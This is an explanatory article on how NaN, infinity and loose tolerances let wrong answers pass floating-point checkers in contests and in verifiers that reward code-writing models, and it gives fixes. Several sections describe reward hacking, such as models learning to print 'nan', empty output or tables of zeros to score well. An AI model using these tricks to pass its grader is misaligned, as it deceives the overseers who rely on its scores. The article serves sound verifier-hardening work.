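# NaN, infinity and tolerance exploits in floating-point answer checkers

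## How numeric answers are checked, and what NaN and infinity are

An answer checker is a program that decides whether the output of another program is correct. Programming contests use checkers to grade submissions, and AI researchers use them to grade and train models that write code. When the expected output is a real number such as 0.3333, the checker usually accepts anything close enough to a reference answer. Some checkers also accept a plainly wrong number, infinity, or NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computer arithmetic produces for operations such as 0/0. This happens partly because of the rules of floating-point arithmetic, the computer's version of scientific notation, and partly because of how the programmer wrote a single comparison.

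### From printed text to verdict

A contestant sends source code to a judge, the system that runs the contest. The judge compiles the code, runs the program on a file of test data and captures the text it prints. Then a checker, also called a special judge, evaluates the output. By the convention in a guide on Codeforces, a large contest site, the checker receives the names of three files: the test data, the participant's output and the jury's answer. It returns a verdict such as "OK" or "wrong answer", or "fail" if the checker itself has broken or the jury's answer turns out to be wrong.

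The guide's simplest example is a checker for the sum of two integers between −1000 and 1000. It reads one integer from the participant's output, rejects it if it is outside −2000 to 2000, and otherwise tests whether it equals the jury's integer.

Numbers with a fractional part need a tolerance, often written epsilon, which is the largest error the checker accepts. ICPC Hong Kong's *Judging Notes* (2024), for a round of an international university contest, count an output as wrong if it differs from the judges' output by more than the specified tolerance.

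The checker receives text, which it must first parse into a number. Many standard parsers, including Python's float function, convert the strings "nan" and "inf" into floating-point values just as they convert "2.5". A submission can therefore give the checker a NaN by printing "nan", without computing one.

Reinforcement learning now uses the same verdict to train models. A model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on contest problems this way, giving a reward of 1 to each generated program that passed every test and 0 to any other. A checker whose verdict serves as the score or reward of an AI system is called a verifier. Its code may be identical to a contest checker's, but the answers it checks now come from an optimisation process.

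### Why exact comparison fails

The easiest checker to write compares the two outputs character by character. He et al. use this as their default, and it works for most contest problems. But 25.4% of the problems in their dataset need a special judging function because they have more than one correct output.

ABC117A, a beginners' problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, is one of these. The input is two integers T and X, each between 1 and 100, and the task is to print T/X with an error of at most 10^-3. The language model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct wrote a program that divides T by X and prints ten decimals. The program is correct and passes all of AtCoder's official tests. It fails the tests in TACO, an older dataset of coding problems, because TACO has no special judging function and compares strings. For example, with T = 1 and X = 2 the program prints 0.5000000000, which doesn't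 match if the reference file holds 0.5.

Parsing both strings into numbers before comparing them fixes that case, but the comparison still fails when the two answers are rounded to different numbers of digits. With T = 1 and X = 3, the program prints 0.3333333333, which does not equal a reference answer with two more digits.

More digits would help only up to a point. Real numbers are usually stored in double precision, which uses 8 bytes and has 53 significant bits and an 11-bit exponent. Nearly all modern processors follow the IEEE 754 standard for this arithmetic. *Lecture Notes on the Status of IEEE Standard 754* (1997), by William Kahan, the standard's leading academic figure, gives the format's range as 4.9 × 10^-324 to 1.8 × 10^308 and its precision as 15 to 17 significant decimal digits. Anything that falls between two representable numbers gets rounded, including 0.1, which has an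 infinite repeating expansion in binary. *Numerical Difficulties in Pre-University Informatics Education and Competitions* (Horváth and Verhoeff, 2003) shows the consequence with a loop that starts at 1.0 and subtracts 0.1 ten times. In double precision the result is about 10^-16 instead of zero. Rounding can also make two correct programs disagree in the last digits if they add the same numbers in different orders.

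Printing a number can lose information too. Horváth and Verhoeff suggest writing the square root of 2 to a file, reading it back and comparing it with the original. The two may well differ. By Kahan's figures, a double is recovered exactly if the program prints 17 significant digits and both conversions round correctly, so Horváth and Verhoeff slightly overstate the problem when they call this inaccuracy unavoidable. Contestants rarely print 17 digits, though, and a checker can't assume that they did.

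The AtCoder editorial *A - Batting Average*, by en_translator, notes that contests seldom ask for an answer rounded to three decimals. They typically accept an absolute or relative error of up to 10^-6 instead, which the editorial attributes to the nature of floating-point numbers. If the true value is 2.0005, one correct program might compute a value too low by less than 10^-15 and print 2.000, while another computes a value too high by as little and prints 2.001, so rounding turns a negligible difference into one of 0.001.

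Horváth and Verhoeff prefer to keep real numbers out of school contests. They had in mind the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose tasks had traditionally used integers and strings. For one task in 2002, the organisers replaced ordinary distance with Manhattan distance (horizontal plus vertical steps) to avoid square roots. This is sound advice for anyone who can choose the problem, but a verifier for scientific or engineering code has to handle real numbers.

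### Absolute and relative error

The absolute error of a submitted value p is its distance from the reference answer j, or |p − j|. The relative error is that distance divided by the size of the reference answer, |p − j| / |j|.

Take ABC117A again, with T = 100 and X = 3, so that j = 33.3333..., and suppose a program prints 33.34.

- Absolute error: |33.34 − 33.3333...| ≈ 0.0067, which is over a tolerance of 10^-3.
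- Relative error: 0.0067 / 33.3333... ≈ 0.0002, which is under it.

The judging function He and colleagues print for this problem accepts an answer if either error is at most 10^-3, so 33.34 passes. Most contests also combine the two errors, and how they do so affects which answers pass.

Relative error has the advantage of not depending on the units. A length that is off by one part in a million in metres is off by the same proportion in miles. However, relative error is undefined when j = 0, so a checker that divides by |j| without guarding against this case will compute 0/0 when a contestant correctly answers zero.

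The reference answer is usually a floating-point result too, so it has its own error. Suppose the exact answer is 1, the jury's program computed 1.0000002, and the problem allows an absolute error of 10^-6. An output of 0.9999991 is within the allowed error of the exact answer, but the checker rejects it because it is 1.1 × 10^-6 from the jury's value. An output of 1.0000011 is 1.1 × 10^-6 from the exact answer, which is too far, but the checker accepts it because it is only 0.9 × 10^-6 from the jury's value. Horváth and Verhoeff, who make this argument in general form, point out that widening the tolerance doesn't fix this, since the checker then accepts more answers that violate the problem statement. Making the jury's program far more accurate than the contestants' programs need to be does help.

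### Where NaN and infinity come from

Every double is a finite number, an infinity (positive or negative) or a NaN. A program written in good faith can produce an infinity or a NaN.

A calculation overflows to infinity when its result is too large for the format. For example, multiplying 10^308 by 10 gives infinity because the largest finite double is about 1.8 × 10^308. Under IEEE 754, dividing a nonzero number by zero also gives infinity, as in 3.0/0.0. Some languages override this default, including Python, which raises an error. Adding 3 to infinity gives infinity, and dividing 3 by infinity gives 0.

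NaN is the result when no number, finite or infinite, would be a reasonable answer. Kahan lists the basic cases:

- 0/0 and ∞/∞
- 0 × ∞
- ∞ − ∞, when the two infinities have the same sign
- the square root of a negative number
- the remainder of a division by zero, or of infinity divided by anything

He would add the logarithm of a negative number and the arcsine of a number greater than 1.

Horváth and Verhoeff give an example in which a program can output NaN because of how it writes a correct formula. Two electrical resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of 1/(1/R₁ + 1/R₂). If both resistances are zero, the inner fractions and their sum are infinite, and 1/∞ gives the correct answer, 0. The textbook simplification, R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂), is algebraically equivalent, but with both resistances zero it computes 0/0 and the program prints NaN.

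Most operations on a NaN give another NaN. This matters for a checker because if p is NaN, then p − j, the absolute error and the relative error are all NaN. The checker then compares a NaN, rather than a large error, with its tolerance.

### What happens when a program compares a NaN

IEEE 754 specifies the result of every such comparison. The table shows the results of the six operators when the left side is NaN and the right side is any value x, including another NaN. For contrast, the last column shows the results when the left side is positive infinity and x is finite.

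| Comparison | Left side is NaN | Left side is +∞, x finite |
|---|---|---|
| left < x | false | false |
| left <= x | false | false |
| left == x | false | false |
| left >= x | false | true |
| left > x | false | true |
| left != x | true | true |

Infinity is greater than every finite number, but NaN has no place in the order. An ordinary number is either less than, equal to or greater than another. The standard adds a fourth relation, "unordered", for any pair that includes a NaN. Comparisons in most programming languages can only return true or false, so "NaN is less than 3" and "NaN is at least 3" both return false, because neither relation holds for an unordered pair. "NaN equals 3" is false for the same reason, so its negation, "NaN is not equal to 3", is true.

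NaN is not equal to itself. One reason is that 0/0 and ∞ − ∞ both give NaN, and nothing suggests that they are the same quantity. Kahan gives a more practical reason, which is that programmers can test for NaN in a language with no built-in test by writing x != x, which is true for NaN and false for every number. A compiler that simplifies x == x to true breaks this test and violates the standard. Programmers still argue about whether the equality rule was a good idea.

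NaN lets a calculation continue after an invalid operation, so that somebody can decide later what went wrong. A program searching for the root of an equation, for instance, can step outside the function's domain, get a NaN and step back. Some earlier machines had a simpler design, with special values that halted the program when touched. The CDC 6600 of the 1960s had "Indefinites" and DEC's PDP-11 had "Reserved Operands", and by Kahan's account nobody used them because they stopped the program. He writes that deferred judgments are usually, but not always, better.

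In a contest or a training run, the checker has to decide whether to accept a NaN. Each of the four ordering comparisons returns "false" and raises a processor flag when it meets a NaN, but few programmers ever check the flag. Kahan warns that "not (x < y)" and "x >= y" are interchangeable for numbers but differ once NaN is involved. The judging function for ABC117A tests whether the error is at most 10^-3, gets "false" and rejects the NaN. A checker that tests whether the error is too large also gets "false", and may accept the NaN.

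### False accepts and false rejects

A checker can fail a correct output, which is a false reject, or pass an incorrect one, which is a false accept. TACO's string comparison produced a false reject on ABC117A. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers, uses A(c) for whether the verifier accepts an output c and T(c) for whether c is correct, so a false accept is any c with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0.

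In a contest, people tend to find out about false rejects because contestants with correct programs complain, but a contestant whose wrong answer was accepted has no reason to report it and may not know it was wrong.

The difference between false rejects and false accepts grows when a model is trained against the checker. A false reject slows learning by withholding reward from good work, while a false accept rewards bad work, so training produces more of it. The model does not need to see the checker's code for this to happen. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that repeated reward feedback is enough, because outputs that score well become more frequent, whatever the reason for the score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised model of training and derives conditions under which average reward rises while correctness falls. Researchers call it reward hacking when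 a model scores well without doing the intended task.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) deliberately introduced errors into verifiers whose correct verdicts were known exactly. As the verifier's error increased, the damage grew 2.3 times as steeply when the verifier was too generous as when it was too strict. That figure comes from four verifiers that check compliance with written policies, so the finding that generosity does more damage probably carries over to numeric checkers better than the exact ratio does.

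Errors scattered across questions are less dangerous, because they give a model no single trick to learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of studies on verifier noise, includes one in which training mostly withstood rewards flipped on up to 40% of questions, though one model collapsed at 30%. A model can learn to exploit an error that the same output always triggers, provided that it ever produces that output. In another study in the synthesis, training on mathematics problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the false accepts were empty outputs, which the model had learned would be rewarded.

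The text "nan" takes little more effort to produce than an empty answer, and a checker with this flaw accepts it on every numeric problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests that it matters how widely an exploit works. In three training setups, hacking increased as the exploit worked on more problems, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so that a trick learned on one problem could not spread to the rest.

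## Why NaN passes a test written as a rejection

A checker can compare an error with its tolerance in two ways. A reject-if test rejects when the error exceeds the tolerance and otherwise accepts:

```
if abs(p - j) > eps:
    reject()
else:
    accept()
```

An accept-if test accepts when the error is within the tolerance and otherwise rejects:

```
if abs(p - j) <= eps:
    accept()
else:
    reject()
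```

For ordinary numbers the two fragments always agree, because the error is either greater than eps or less than or equal to it. This table traces both with a reference answer j = 2 and a tolerance eps = 0.001.

| p | Error | error > eps | Reject-if verdict | error <= eps | Accept-if verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0004 | 0.0004 | false | accept | true | accept |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | true | reject | false | reject |
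| +∞ | +∞ | true | reject | false | reject |
| NaN | NaN | false | **accept** | false | reject |

In the last row, both comparisons are false, so each fragment runs its "else" branch and gives NaN whatever verdict the programmer put there.

Programmers have a decent reason to write the rejection. Most outputs contain many numbers, so the checker loops over them, stops at the first bad one and accepts only if it reaches the end. One good number is no reason to accept the whole output, so the accept-if fragment doesn't fit inside the loop. The fix is to keep the loop and negate the acceptance condition:

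```
if not (abs(p - j) <= eps):
    reject()
```

With NaN the inner comparison is false, "not" makes it true, and the checker rejects. The line looks like a clumsy way to write abs(p - j) > eps, and some tools will flag it. For example, the Python style checker Pylint has a rule called unnecessary-negation that recommends the shorter form. A comment next to the line is worthwhile because simplifying it would reintroduce the bug.

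A checker that rejects an answer only when both its absolute and relative errors exceed eps still accepts NaN, because both comparisons involve NaN and are therefore false.

The same mistake occurs in other programs that validate numbers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Python guide includes a deliberately faulty function that returns False if an account balance is at most zero and True otherwise. Given the text "NaN", it returns True. The function first checks for NaN, but it does so by testing whether the value equals float("NaN"), which is never true. Another example in the guide limits a package to 100 units by raising an error if the new total would exceed 100. Adding NaN raises no error and makes the total NaN. The limit then stops working, because the total stays NaN whatever anyone adds.

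### Which parsers read "nan"

Parsers differ in which spellings of NaN and infinity they take.

| Parser | nan | NaN | inf | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python float() | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C strtod and scanf | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C++ streams, under the standard | no | no | no | no |
| Java Double.valueOf | no | yes | no | yes |
| Python json.loads | no | yes | no | yes |

*Make float documentation more accurate*, a revision of Python's manual, gives a grammar that allows "nan", "inf" and "infinity" in any capitalization, with an optional sign. C's strtod function accepts the same words, according to GNU's *Parsing of Floats*, as well as "nan(…)", where the characters in brackets select one of several internal representations of NaN. Qt's *CertC-FLP04* reproduces a warning from SEI CERT, a secure-coding group at Carnegie Mellon University, that users can enter these values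 directly into a program through scanf, C's formatted-input function.

Java is stricter about spelling, accepting only "NaN" and "Infinity" with that exact capitalisation and throwing an exception for "nan" (OpenJDK, *Class Double*). This offers little protection, because a Java program that computes a NaN prints it as "NaN". Java's Scanner class, which many programs use to read input, also accepts localised forms of both values, according to OpenJDK's documentation.

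The JSON specification does not permit NaN or infinity, but Python's json module reads "NaN", "Infinity" and "-Infinity" by default. A developer can pass it a parse_constant function that rejects them. That function doesn't catch 1e9999, which is valid JSON and overflows to infinity. C's scanf and Java's Double.valueOf also turn 1e9999 into infinity, so a filter on the words "inf" and "infinity" does not keep infinities out.

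C++ streams are an exception. Clow (2014), in *Inconsistency in parsing floating point numbers*, reported to the C++ standards committee that streams failed on "nan", "inf" and hexadecimal numbers, although they were supposed to convert numbers by strtod's rules. A stream first collects the characters that may belong to a number, and the permitted characters did not include n or i. The committee's fix, approved in 2021, added hexadecimal numbers but left out NaN and infinity because the bracketed form of "nan" would have been complicated to support.

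Until version 19, libc++, the LLVM compiler project's C++ library, departed from the standard by reading "nan" and "inf" from streams. Jiang and de Wever (2024), in *LWG2381*, changed it so that the read fails and stores 0, though they note that the change does not work for programs built to run on older Apple systems. The same checker source can therefore read a NaN with one version of the library and fail to read it with the next.

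A failed read is safe only if the checker tests the stream's error state. Otherwise, it compares the stored 0 with the reference answer, and "nan" passes whenever the right answer is 0. Similarly, C's strtod returns zero when it finds no number. Zero is also a valid result, so GNU's manual tells programmers to check for errors separately.

Before 2015, Microsoft's C library printed some NaNs as "-1.#IND". A C parser that converts the beginning of a string and ignores the rest reads this as −1, which many contest problems use to mean "no solution".

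### NaN computed from ordinary numbers

Refusing the word "nan" does not settle the matter, because a checker can compute a NaN itself from output that contains only plain numbers.

Suppose a problem asks for the side lengths of a triangle with a given area. If the sides are a, b and c, and s is half their sum, a natural checker computes the area with Heron's formula, √(s(s−a)(s−b)(s−c)), and rejects the answer if the area differs from the target by more than eps. A contestant prints "1 2 4". No such triangle exists, because 1 + 2 < 4. With s = 3.5, the product under the root is 3.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 × (−0.5) = −6.5625. In C++ its square root is NaN, so the comparison with eps is false and "1 2 4" passes for every target area.

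Overflow can also produce NaN from finite input. To test whether two submitted points lie on one line through the origin, a checker can compute x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ and reject if its absolute value exceeds a tolerance. The points (10^200, 10^200) and (10^200, 2 × 10^200) do not lie on one such line, but both products exceed the largest double, so the checker computes ∞ − ∞, gets NaN and accepts. These points would pass a finiteness test on the input, so the checker has to test the computed result too, or limit the size of the coordinates.

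Whether an invalid operation returns NaN or raises an error depends on the language and library. Python's own floating-point tests show that ∞ − ∞ gives NaN without an error, while the sine of infinity raises one. Python's square-root function also raises an error for a negative number, so a Python version of the triangle checker would crash on "1 2 4" rather than accept it. NumPy, the numerical library that many Python verifiers use, returns NaN with a warning instead. The overflow example gives NaN even in plain Python, because multiplication there overflows without an error.

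Correct output can also produce a NaN. Suppose the answer is a direction, and the contestant prints the unit vector at 45 degrees as (0.7071068, 0.7071068), correct to seven decimals. The checker finds the angle between this and the reference direction by taking the arccosine of their dot product. Rounding makes the dot product about 1.00000003. No angle has a cosine above 1, so the arccosine is NaN.

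In that example, the reject-if test accepts a right answer by luck, and the accept-if test rejects it. The same thing happens when a checker computes relative error with p and j both zero. Switching a checker to the accept-if form may therefore cause false rejects by exposing faults in the formula. Each fault has its own fix, such as limiting the cosine to the range from −1 to 1 or handling j = 0 separately.

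### Maximum, sum and sort

Some checkers keep track of the largest error and compare it with the tolerance once, at the end, instead of testing each number as they go. They usually update the largest error with `worst = max(err, worst)` or `worst = max(worst, err)`.

The two-argument max in Python and in C++'s standard library returns its first argument unless the second is greater. The table shows how both versions of the line process three errors, 100, NaN and 0.

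| After error | max(err, worst) | max(worst, err) |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NaN | NaN | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the middle column, 100 is not greater than NaN, so max returns its first argument, the NaN. At the next step, NaN is not greater than 0, so max returns 0 and the error of 100 is lost. The worst error is now 0, which is within the tolerance, so even an accept-if test passes. A contestant can print any number of wrong values, then "nan", and pass if the values after it are right.

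With the arguments swapped, the checker keeps the 100 and rejects this output, but it drops the NaN. An output of only NaNs therefore leaves the worst error at its starting value of 0 and passes.

C programmers often define max as "a if a > b, otherwise b", which returns the second argument when the comparison fails and so swaps the two columns. C's library function fmax returns the number whenever exactly one argument is NaN, so it drops the NaN in either order. GNU's *Infinity and NaN* lists it among the functions that can take a NaN and return something else. Java's Math.max and NumPy's maximum return NaN if either argument is NaN, so the record stays NaN to the end and an accept-if test rejects the answer. It's simpler to test each error inside the loop than to depend on which max the language supplies.

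A sum handles NaN more reliably than a maximum, because NaN plus anything is NaN. If the checker accepts an output only when the average error is within the tolerance, a single NaN makes the output fail. If it instead rejects only when the average exceeds the tolerance, a single NaN makes the output pass, however many other values are wrong. A few operations also lose the NaN. In Python's tests, NaN to the power 0 and 1 to the power NaN both equal 1, so a scoring formula with an exponent can turn a NaN into an ordinary number.

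Sorting relies on comparisons, so it fails too. Python's sort returns the list 100, NaN, 0 unchanged. It looks for an element smaller than the one before it, and both "NaN < 100" and "0 < NaN" are false, so it treats the list as already sorted. A checker that takes the last element as the largest error gets 0. C++'s standard sort function requires a consistent ordering, and its behaviour is undefined without one.

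OpenSSF's guide advises programmers to strip NaN values before calling statistics functions that sort or count. That is reasonable for a dataset that uses NaN to mark missing entries, but a checker that did this would delete incorrect answers before grading them.

### NaN coordinates in a constructed answer

Some problems have no reference answer. The contestant submits a construction, such as a set of coordinates, and the checker tests whether it meets a list of constraints. Programmers naturally write each constraint as a condition for rejecting the submission.

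Take a problem that asks for ten circles inside a square with sides of length 1, with no two overlapping, and awards the sum of the radii as the score. A straightforward checker might look like this:

```
for each circle (x, y, r):
    if x - r < 0 or x + r > 1: reject()
    if y - r < 0 or y + r > 1: reject()
for each pair of circles:
    if distance(centre1, centre2) < r1 + r2: reject()
```

Checking ten circles takes 40 comparisons with the walls and 45 between pairs of circles. If every centre is at (NaN, NaN) and every radius is 1000, then every x − r, y + r and distance is NaN, so all 85 comparisons are false and nothing triggers a rejection. The score is 10,000. A valid answer always scores below 5, because a circle that fits in the square has a radius of at most 0.5.

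When a checker compares submissions with a reference answer, a NaN can earn at most the credit for a right answer, but in this problem it removes the only limits on the score. A less blatant submission, with nine properly placed circles and a tenth whose centre is NaN, passes the same tests, and the tenth circle can have any radius.

Each constraint needs to be rewritten like the tolerance test, so that the checker rejects unless x − r is at least 0, and rejects unless the distance is at least r₁ + r₂. This stops the attack above, but a NaN coordinate can still pass the distance test if the checker uses hypot, C's function for the length of a hypotenuse. When one argument of hypot is infinite, the result is infinity, even if the other is NaN. A point at (∞, NaN) is therefore infinitely far from every finite point and satisfies any minimum-distance rule between them. The wall constraints would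 reject it here, but a problem set in the open plane has none. A checker for such problems should also test that each coordinate is finite.

### Compiler options that remove the test

A compiler can remove a correct NaN test from a checker. In GCC and Clang, two of the main C and C++ compilers, the option -ffast-math speeds up arithmetic by relaxing the IEEE 754 rules. It also turns on -ffinite-math-only, which lets the compiler assume that no NaN or infinity ever occurs.

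On that assumption, isnan(p) is always false, so the compiler may delete the test and the code that rejects. It may also delete the older test, p != p, for the same reason. Kahan's objection to compilers that simplify x == x does not apply to this mode, because the programmer chose it.

The assumption that there are no NaNs also undoes the rewriting of the comparison, because "not (err <= eps)" and "err > eps" then mean the same thing and the compiler may produce identical machine code for both. Even an accept-if test can then accept a NaN. When a PC processor compares a NaN with a number, it sets the flags for both "below" and "equal", so a "jump if below or equal" instruction will jump. The compiler normally arranges the code to prevent a wrong result, but with -ffinite-math-only it doesn't have to.

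Contestants can turn this option on in their own programs without affecting the verdict. It becomes dangerous when someone builds the checker with the same settings, for instance because one script compiles everything or the author copied a line with -Ofast, an optimisation level that includes -ffast-math. The checker should be compiled separately, without these options. An author who can't control the options can examine the value's bits as an integer, because the compiler's assumption applies only to floating-point values. A double is NaN or infinite exactly when all 11 exponent bits are ones.

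### What the secure-coding rules cover

Guides to secure programming have warned about NaN in user input for years, mostly for programs that handle money. The faulty example in SEI CERT's *NUM08-J. Check floating-point inputs for exceptional values* is a Java function that takes a deposit. It raises an error if the deposit is at least the largest double minus the current balance, and otherwise adds the deposit to the balance. A user who types "NaN" gets past the range test and turns the balance into NaN. The corrected version tests for infinity and NaN before it checks the range. The rule exempts programs that expect these values, as long as they handle them properly and the documentation says so.

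CERT rates the severity as low, and the harms it considers are miscalculation, inconsistent behaviour and denial of service. The rating may be fair for a program that would soon fail visibly. But a checker that accepts a NaN keeps running and reports success, so the rating is a poor guide to how serious the flaw is in a checker.

Automatic tools find only part of the problem. SEI CERT's *NUM07-J. Do not attempt comparisons with NaN* says that detecting comparisons with the NaN constant is straightforward, but that deciding whether a program handles every unordered result correctly is not feasible in general.

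CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known kinds of mistake, has rules for the easier case, an explicit comparison with NaN. *Wrong NaN comparison* looks for Java expressions such as x == Double.NaN, which are always false, and *Comparison with NaN* does the same for JavaScript. These rules would catch a failed attempt to guard against NaN, but they don't cover the reject-if test, which never mentions NaN.

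CERT suggests following untrusted values through the program instead. The check in Qt's code analyser works along these lines and flags floating-point values that a program uses before testing them for exceptional values. By default it covers six functions of the scanf family, but not strtod. For Python, OpenSSF lists "no detection" for the security scanner Bandit 1.7.4.

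## What infinities and tolerance rules let through

A checker that rejects every NaN can still accept wrong answers, either because its tolerance is too generous for the size of the answer or because one of the two numbers is infinite. Most numeric checkers use one of four rules. With ε as the tolerance, they accept a submitted value p for a reference answer j under these conditions:

- Absolute rule: |p − j| ≤ ε
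- Relative rule: |p − j| ≤ ε|j|
- Either rule: |p − j| ≤ ε · max(1, |j|)
- Sum rule: |p − j| ≤ a + r|j|

The either rule expresses the usual contest wording, "absolute or relative error", as one formula. An error within ε or ε|j| is within the larger of the two, which is ε · max(1, |j|). A forum post by abhinav_700, *Can't understand the meaning of absolute or relative error*, quotes a problem statement that writes the same rule as |X − Y| / max(1, |Y|) ≤ 10^-6, where X is the contestant's answer and Y is the jury's.

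The sum rule adds the limits set by an absolute tolerance a and a relative tolerance r. NumPy's testing function assert_allclose works this way.

The table shows which values each rule accepts when every tolerance is 10^-6.

| Rule | j = 10^-9 | j = 1 | j = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | −9.99 × 10^-7 to 1.001 × 10^-6 | 0.999999 to 1.000001 | 10^9 ± 0.000001 |
| Relative | 0.999999 × 10^-9 to 1.000001 × 10^-9 | 0.999999 to 1.000001 | 999,999,000 to 1,000,001,000 |
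| Either | as absolute | 0.999999 to 1.000001 | as relative |
| Sum | as absolute, wider by 10^-15 each way | 0.999998 to 1.000002 | as relative, wider by 10^-6 each way |

The rules hardly differ at j = 1, so an author who tests a checker only on answers of ordinary size won't notice which rule it uses.

### The absolute rule

An absolute limit makes sense when the answer comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The documentation of Boost, a collection of C++ libraries, gives the example sin(x) − sin(4x). Near x = π/5, both sines are about 0.588 and cancel. Each has a rounding error of roughly 10^-16, but their difference may be that small too, so even a careful program can have a relative error of 100%. The documentation recommends testing the absolute error in such cases, starting with a limit of machine epsilon (about 2.2 × 10^-16 for doubles) times the largest value being combined.

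An absolute tolerance of 10^-6 lets wrong answers through when the correct answer is very small. Suppose a problem asks for the probability that n fair coins all land heads. From n = 20 on, the answer 2^-n is below 10^-6, so a program that prints 0 passes. For n = 30, even −0.0000009 passes, although no probability is negative. If every test has n ≥ 20, a program that always prints 0 gets full marks.

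Some graders use a much looser limit. CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, which evaluates solutions to Codeforces problems, allows an absolute error of just under 0.01 on every number, whatever precision the problem statement asks for. It therefore accepts 0 as the answer for any probability below 1%.

The absolute rule is too strict for large answers. Above 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, neighbouring doubles are at least 1.9 × 10^-6 apart, so a limit of 10^-6 accepts only the exact double that the jury's program produced. The rule is also too loose for very small answers. In the mailing-list discussion *PEP 485*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, wrote that 10^-12 is "about as large as infinity" for somebody working with quantities around 10^-100.

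### The relative rule

The C FAQ's *What's a good way to check for "close enough" floating-point equality?* recommends a relative limit because the absolute accuracy of a floating-point value varies with its size. A relative limit requires the same number of correct digits whether the answer is 10^-9 or 10^9. It also rejects the program that prints 0 for every small probability, since 0 has a relative error of 1 whenever j is not zero.

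The FAQ adds that the value used as the scale must not be zero. If j = 0, the limit ε|j| is also 0, and only an exact zero passes. The checker then rejects a program that computes sin(π) in double precision, because the program has to round π first and gets about 1.2 × 10^-16 instead of 0.

A relative tolerance can also reject a correct answer. If the exact answer is 0 but the jury's program computed 1.2 × 10^-16, a contestant who prints 0 has a relative error of 1 and fails.

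In *PEP 485*, the proposal that gave Python its isclose function, Barker (2015) considered a special tolerance only for when one value is exactly zero. He rejected it because 10^-10 could then be "close" to 0 but not to 10^-11. A checker with this exception would still fail the contestant in the last example unless it also applied the exception when p is zero, but then 0 would again pass for every small j.

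Rounding can also shift the edges of the accepted interval. maroonrk reported a case from an AtCoder contest in which the jury's answer was 331997010.5 and a contestant printed 331997342.4970105. The difference is about 332, a relative error of exactly the permitted 10^-6, so the answer should have passed, but the checker rejected it. Testlib, a C++ library that many contest checkers use, added 10^-15 to the values it compared to allow for rounding, but that is too small to change a number in the hundreds of millions in double precision. maroonrk submitted a fix.

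### Combining the two limits

The either rule avoids most false rejects because it has a usable limit at j = 0 and allows for the limited precision of large doubles. When TranThuyLuc asked on Codeforces why its checkers use this formula, someone replied that it accepts strictly more answers than the absolute rule. The two rules are essentially the same for numbers below 1, such as probabilities, but differ for large ones. With ε = 10^-9 and a jury answer of 1,000,000, the either rule accepts answers from 999,999.999 to 1,000,000.001.

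The drawback of the either rule is that it always applies the looser of the two limits. It accepts 0 for every tiny probability, as the absolute rule does, and accepts errors in the hundreds on answers in the hundreds of millions, as the relative rule does.

The sum rule behaves much the same. Barker objects that when the two limits are of similar size, the allowed error is about twice what the user expects. That is the worst case, because the sum of two positive numbers is never more than twice the larger one. Halving both a and r therefore makes the sum rule never looser than the either rule with the original values. There is also a reasonable argument for adding the limits. A program that prints six decimals has a rounding error of up to 5 × 10^-7 and a calculation error that grows with the answer, and these two errors add up.

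Barker's more serious objection is that the absolute limit outweighs the relative one when the values are small compared with a, so a stricter r makes no difference. The sum rule accepts 0 whenever |j| is at most a/(1 − r), which is almost equal to a.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that a table of zeros passes one of the problems in KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The problem asks for a softmax, which turns each row of a table into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a correct entry is about 2.5 × 10^-6. KernelBench compares outputs with PyTorch's allclose function, which adds the absolute and relative tolerances, and sets both to 10^-2 for 16-bit numbers. The absolute tolerance alone is about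 four thousand times larger than a correct entry.

Zeros also passed on three other problems among the 60 that Agarwal and colleagues examined. With 32-bit numbers, for which KernelBench uses a tolerance of 10^-4, zeros still passed on two of the four problems. One kernel in their own results wrote to only 0.3% of its output and scored 283 times the baseline speed. They investigated it because that speed is physically impossible for the operation. Another wrong kernel, discussed below, had a believable speed and so was less likely to attract attention.

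A quick precaution is to compare the largest reference value with the absolute tolerance. When Agarwal and colleagues built their own benchmark, the first draft had a problem whose largest correct output was 0.0125, only 1.25 times the tolerance. They changed the test data until the smallest such ratio was 38.9.

They also propose two limits that scale with the whole output. One requires the largest error to be below 5% of the largest reference value. The other requires the square root of the sum of squared errors to be below 2% of the square root of the sum of squared reference values. A table of zeros fails both, since its error is 100%. But these limits are loose for small entries next to large ones. If the correct output is (1000, 1), the second entry can be anything from about −19 to 21 and still pass. If small entries matter, a checker can also limit the error in each entry.

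### Integers judged as reals

Many problems ask for a count, and a checker that treats it as a real number will accept neighbouring integers. Under the relative or either rule with ε = 10^-6, if the correct count is 10^9, the checker accepts all 2,001 integers from 999,999,000 to 1,000,001,000, only one of which is right. The first wrong integers pass at j = 1,000,000, where the limit reaches 1. For smaller counts the checker is as strict as an exact comparison, so small test cases do not reveal the problem.

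A relative tolerance on a large count lets through the errors that counting programs tend to make, such as including an endpoint twice. It can also let through a program that doesn't count anything. There are 346,065,536,839 primes below 10^13. The logarithmic integral, a standard estimate that takes a few lines of code, is too high by 108,971. Its relative error is 3.1 × 10^-7, so it passes a check with a relative tolerance of 10^-6.

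Problem setters sometimes have a reason to treat whole numbers as reals. Codeforces user fonmagnus posted about a problem whose answers are always whole or half numbers, which makes a real-valued output natural. The jury's answer was 40,759,558, and the contestant's program printed 40,759,600. The program had computed the right value, but C++ prints only six significant digits by default. The checker allowed an error of 40.76 and rejected the answer for being off by 42. That tolerance still admitted 163 different whole or half numbers, only one of which was correct.

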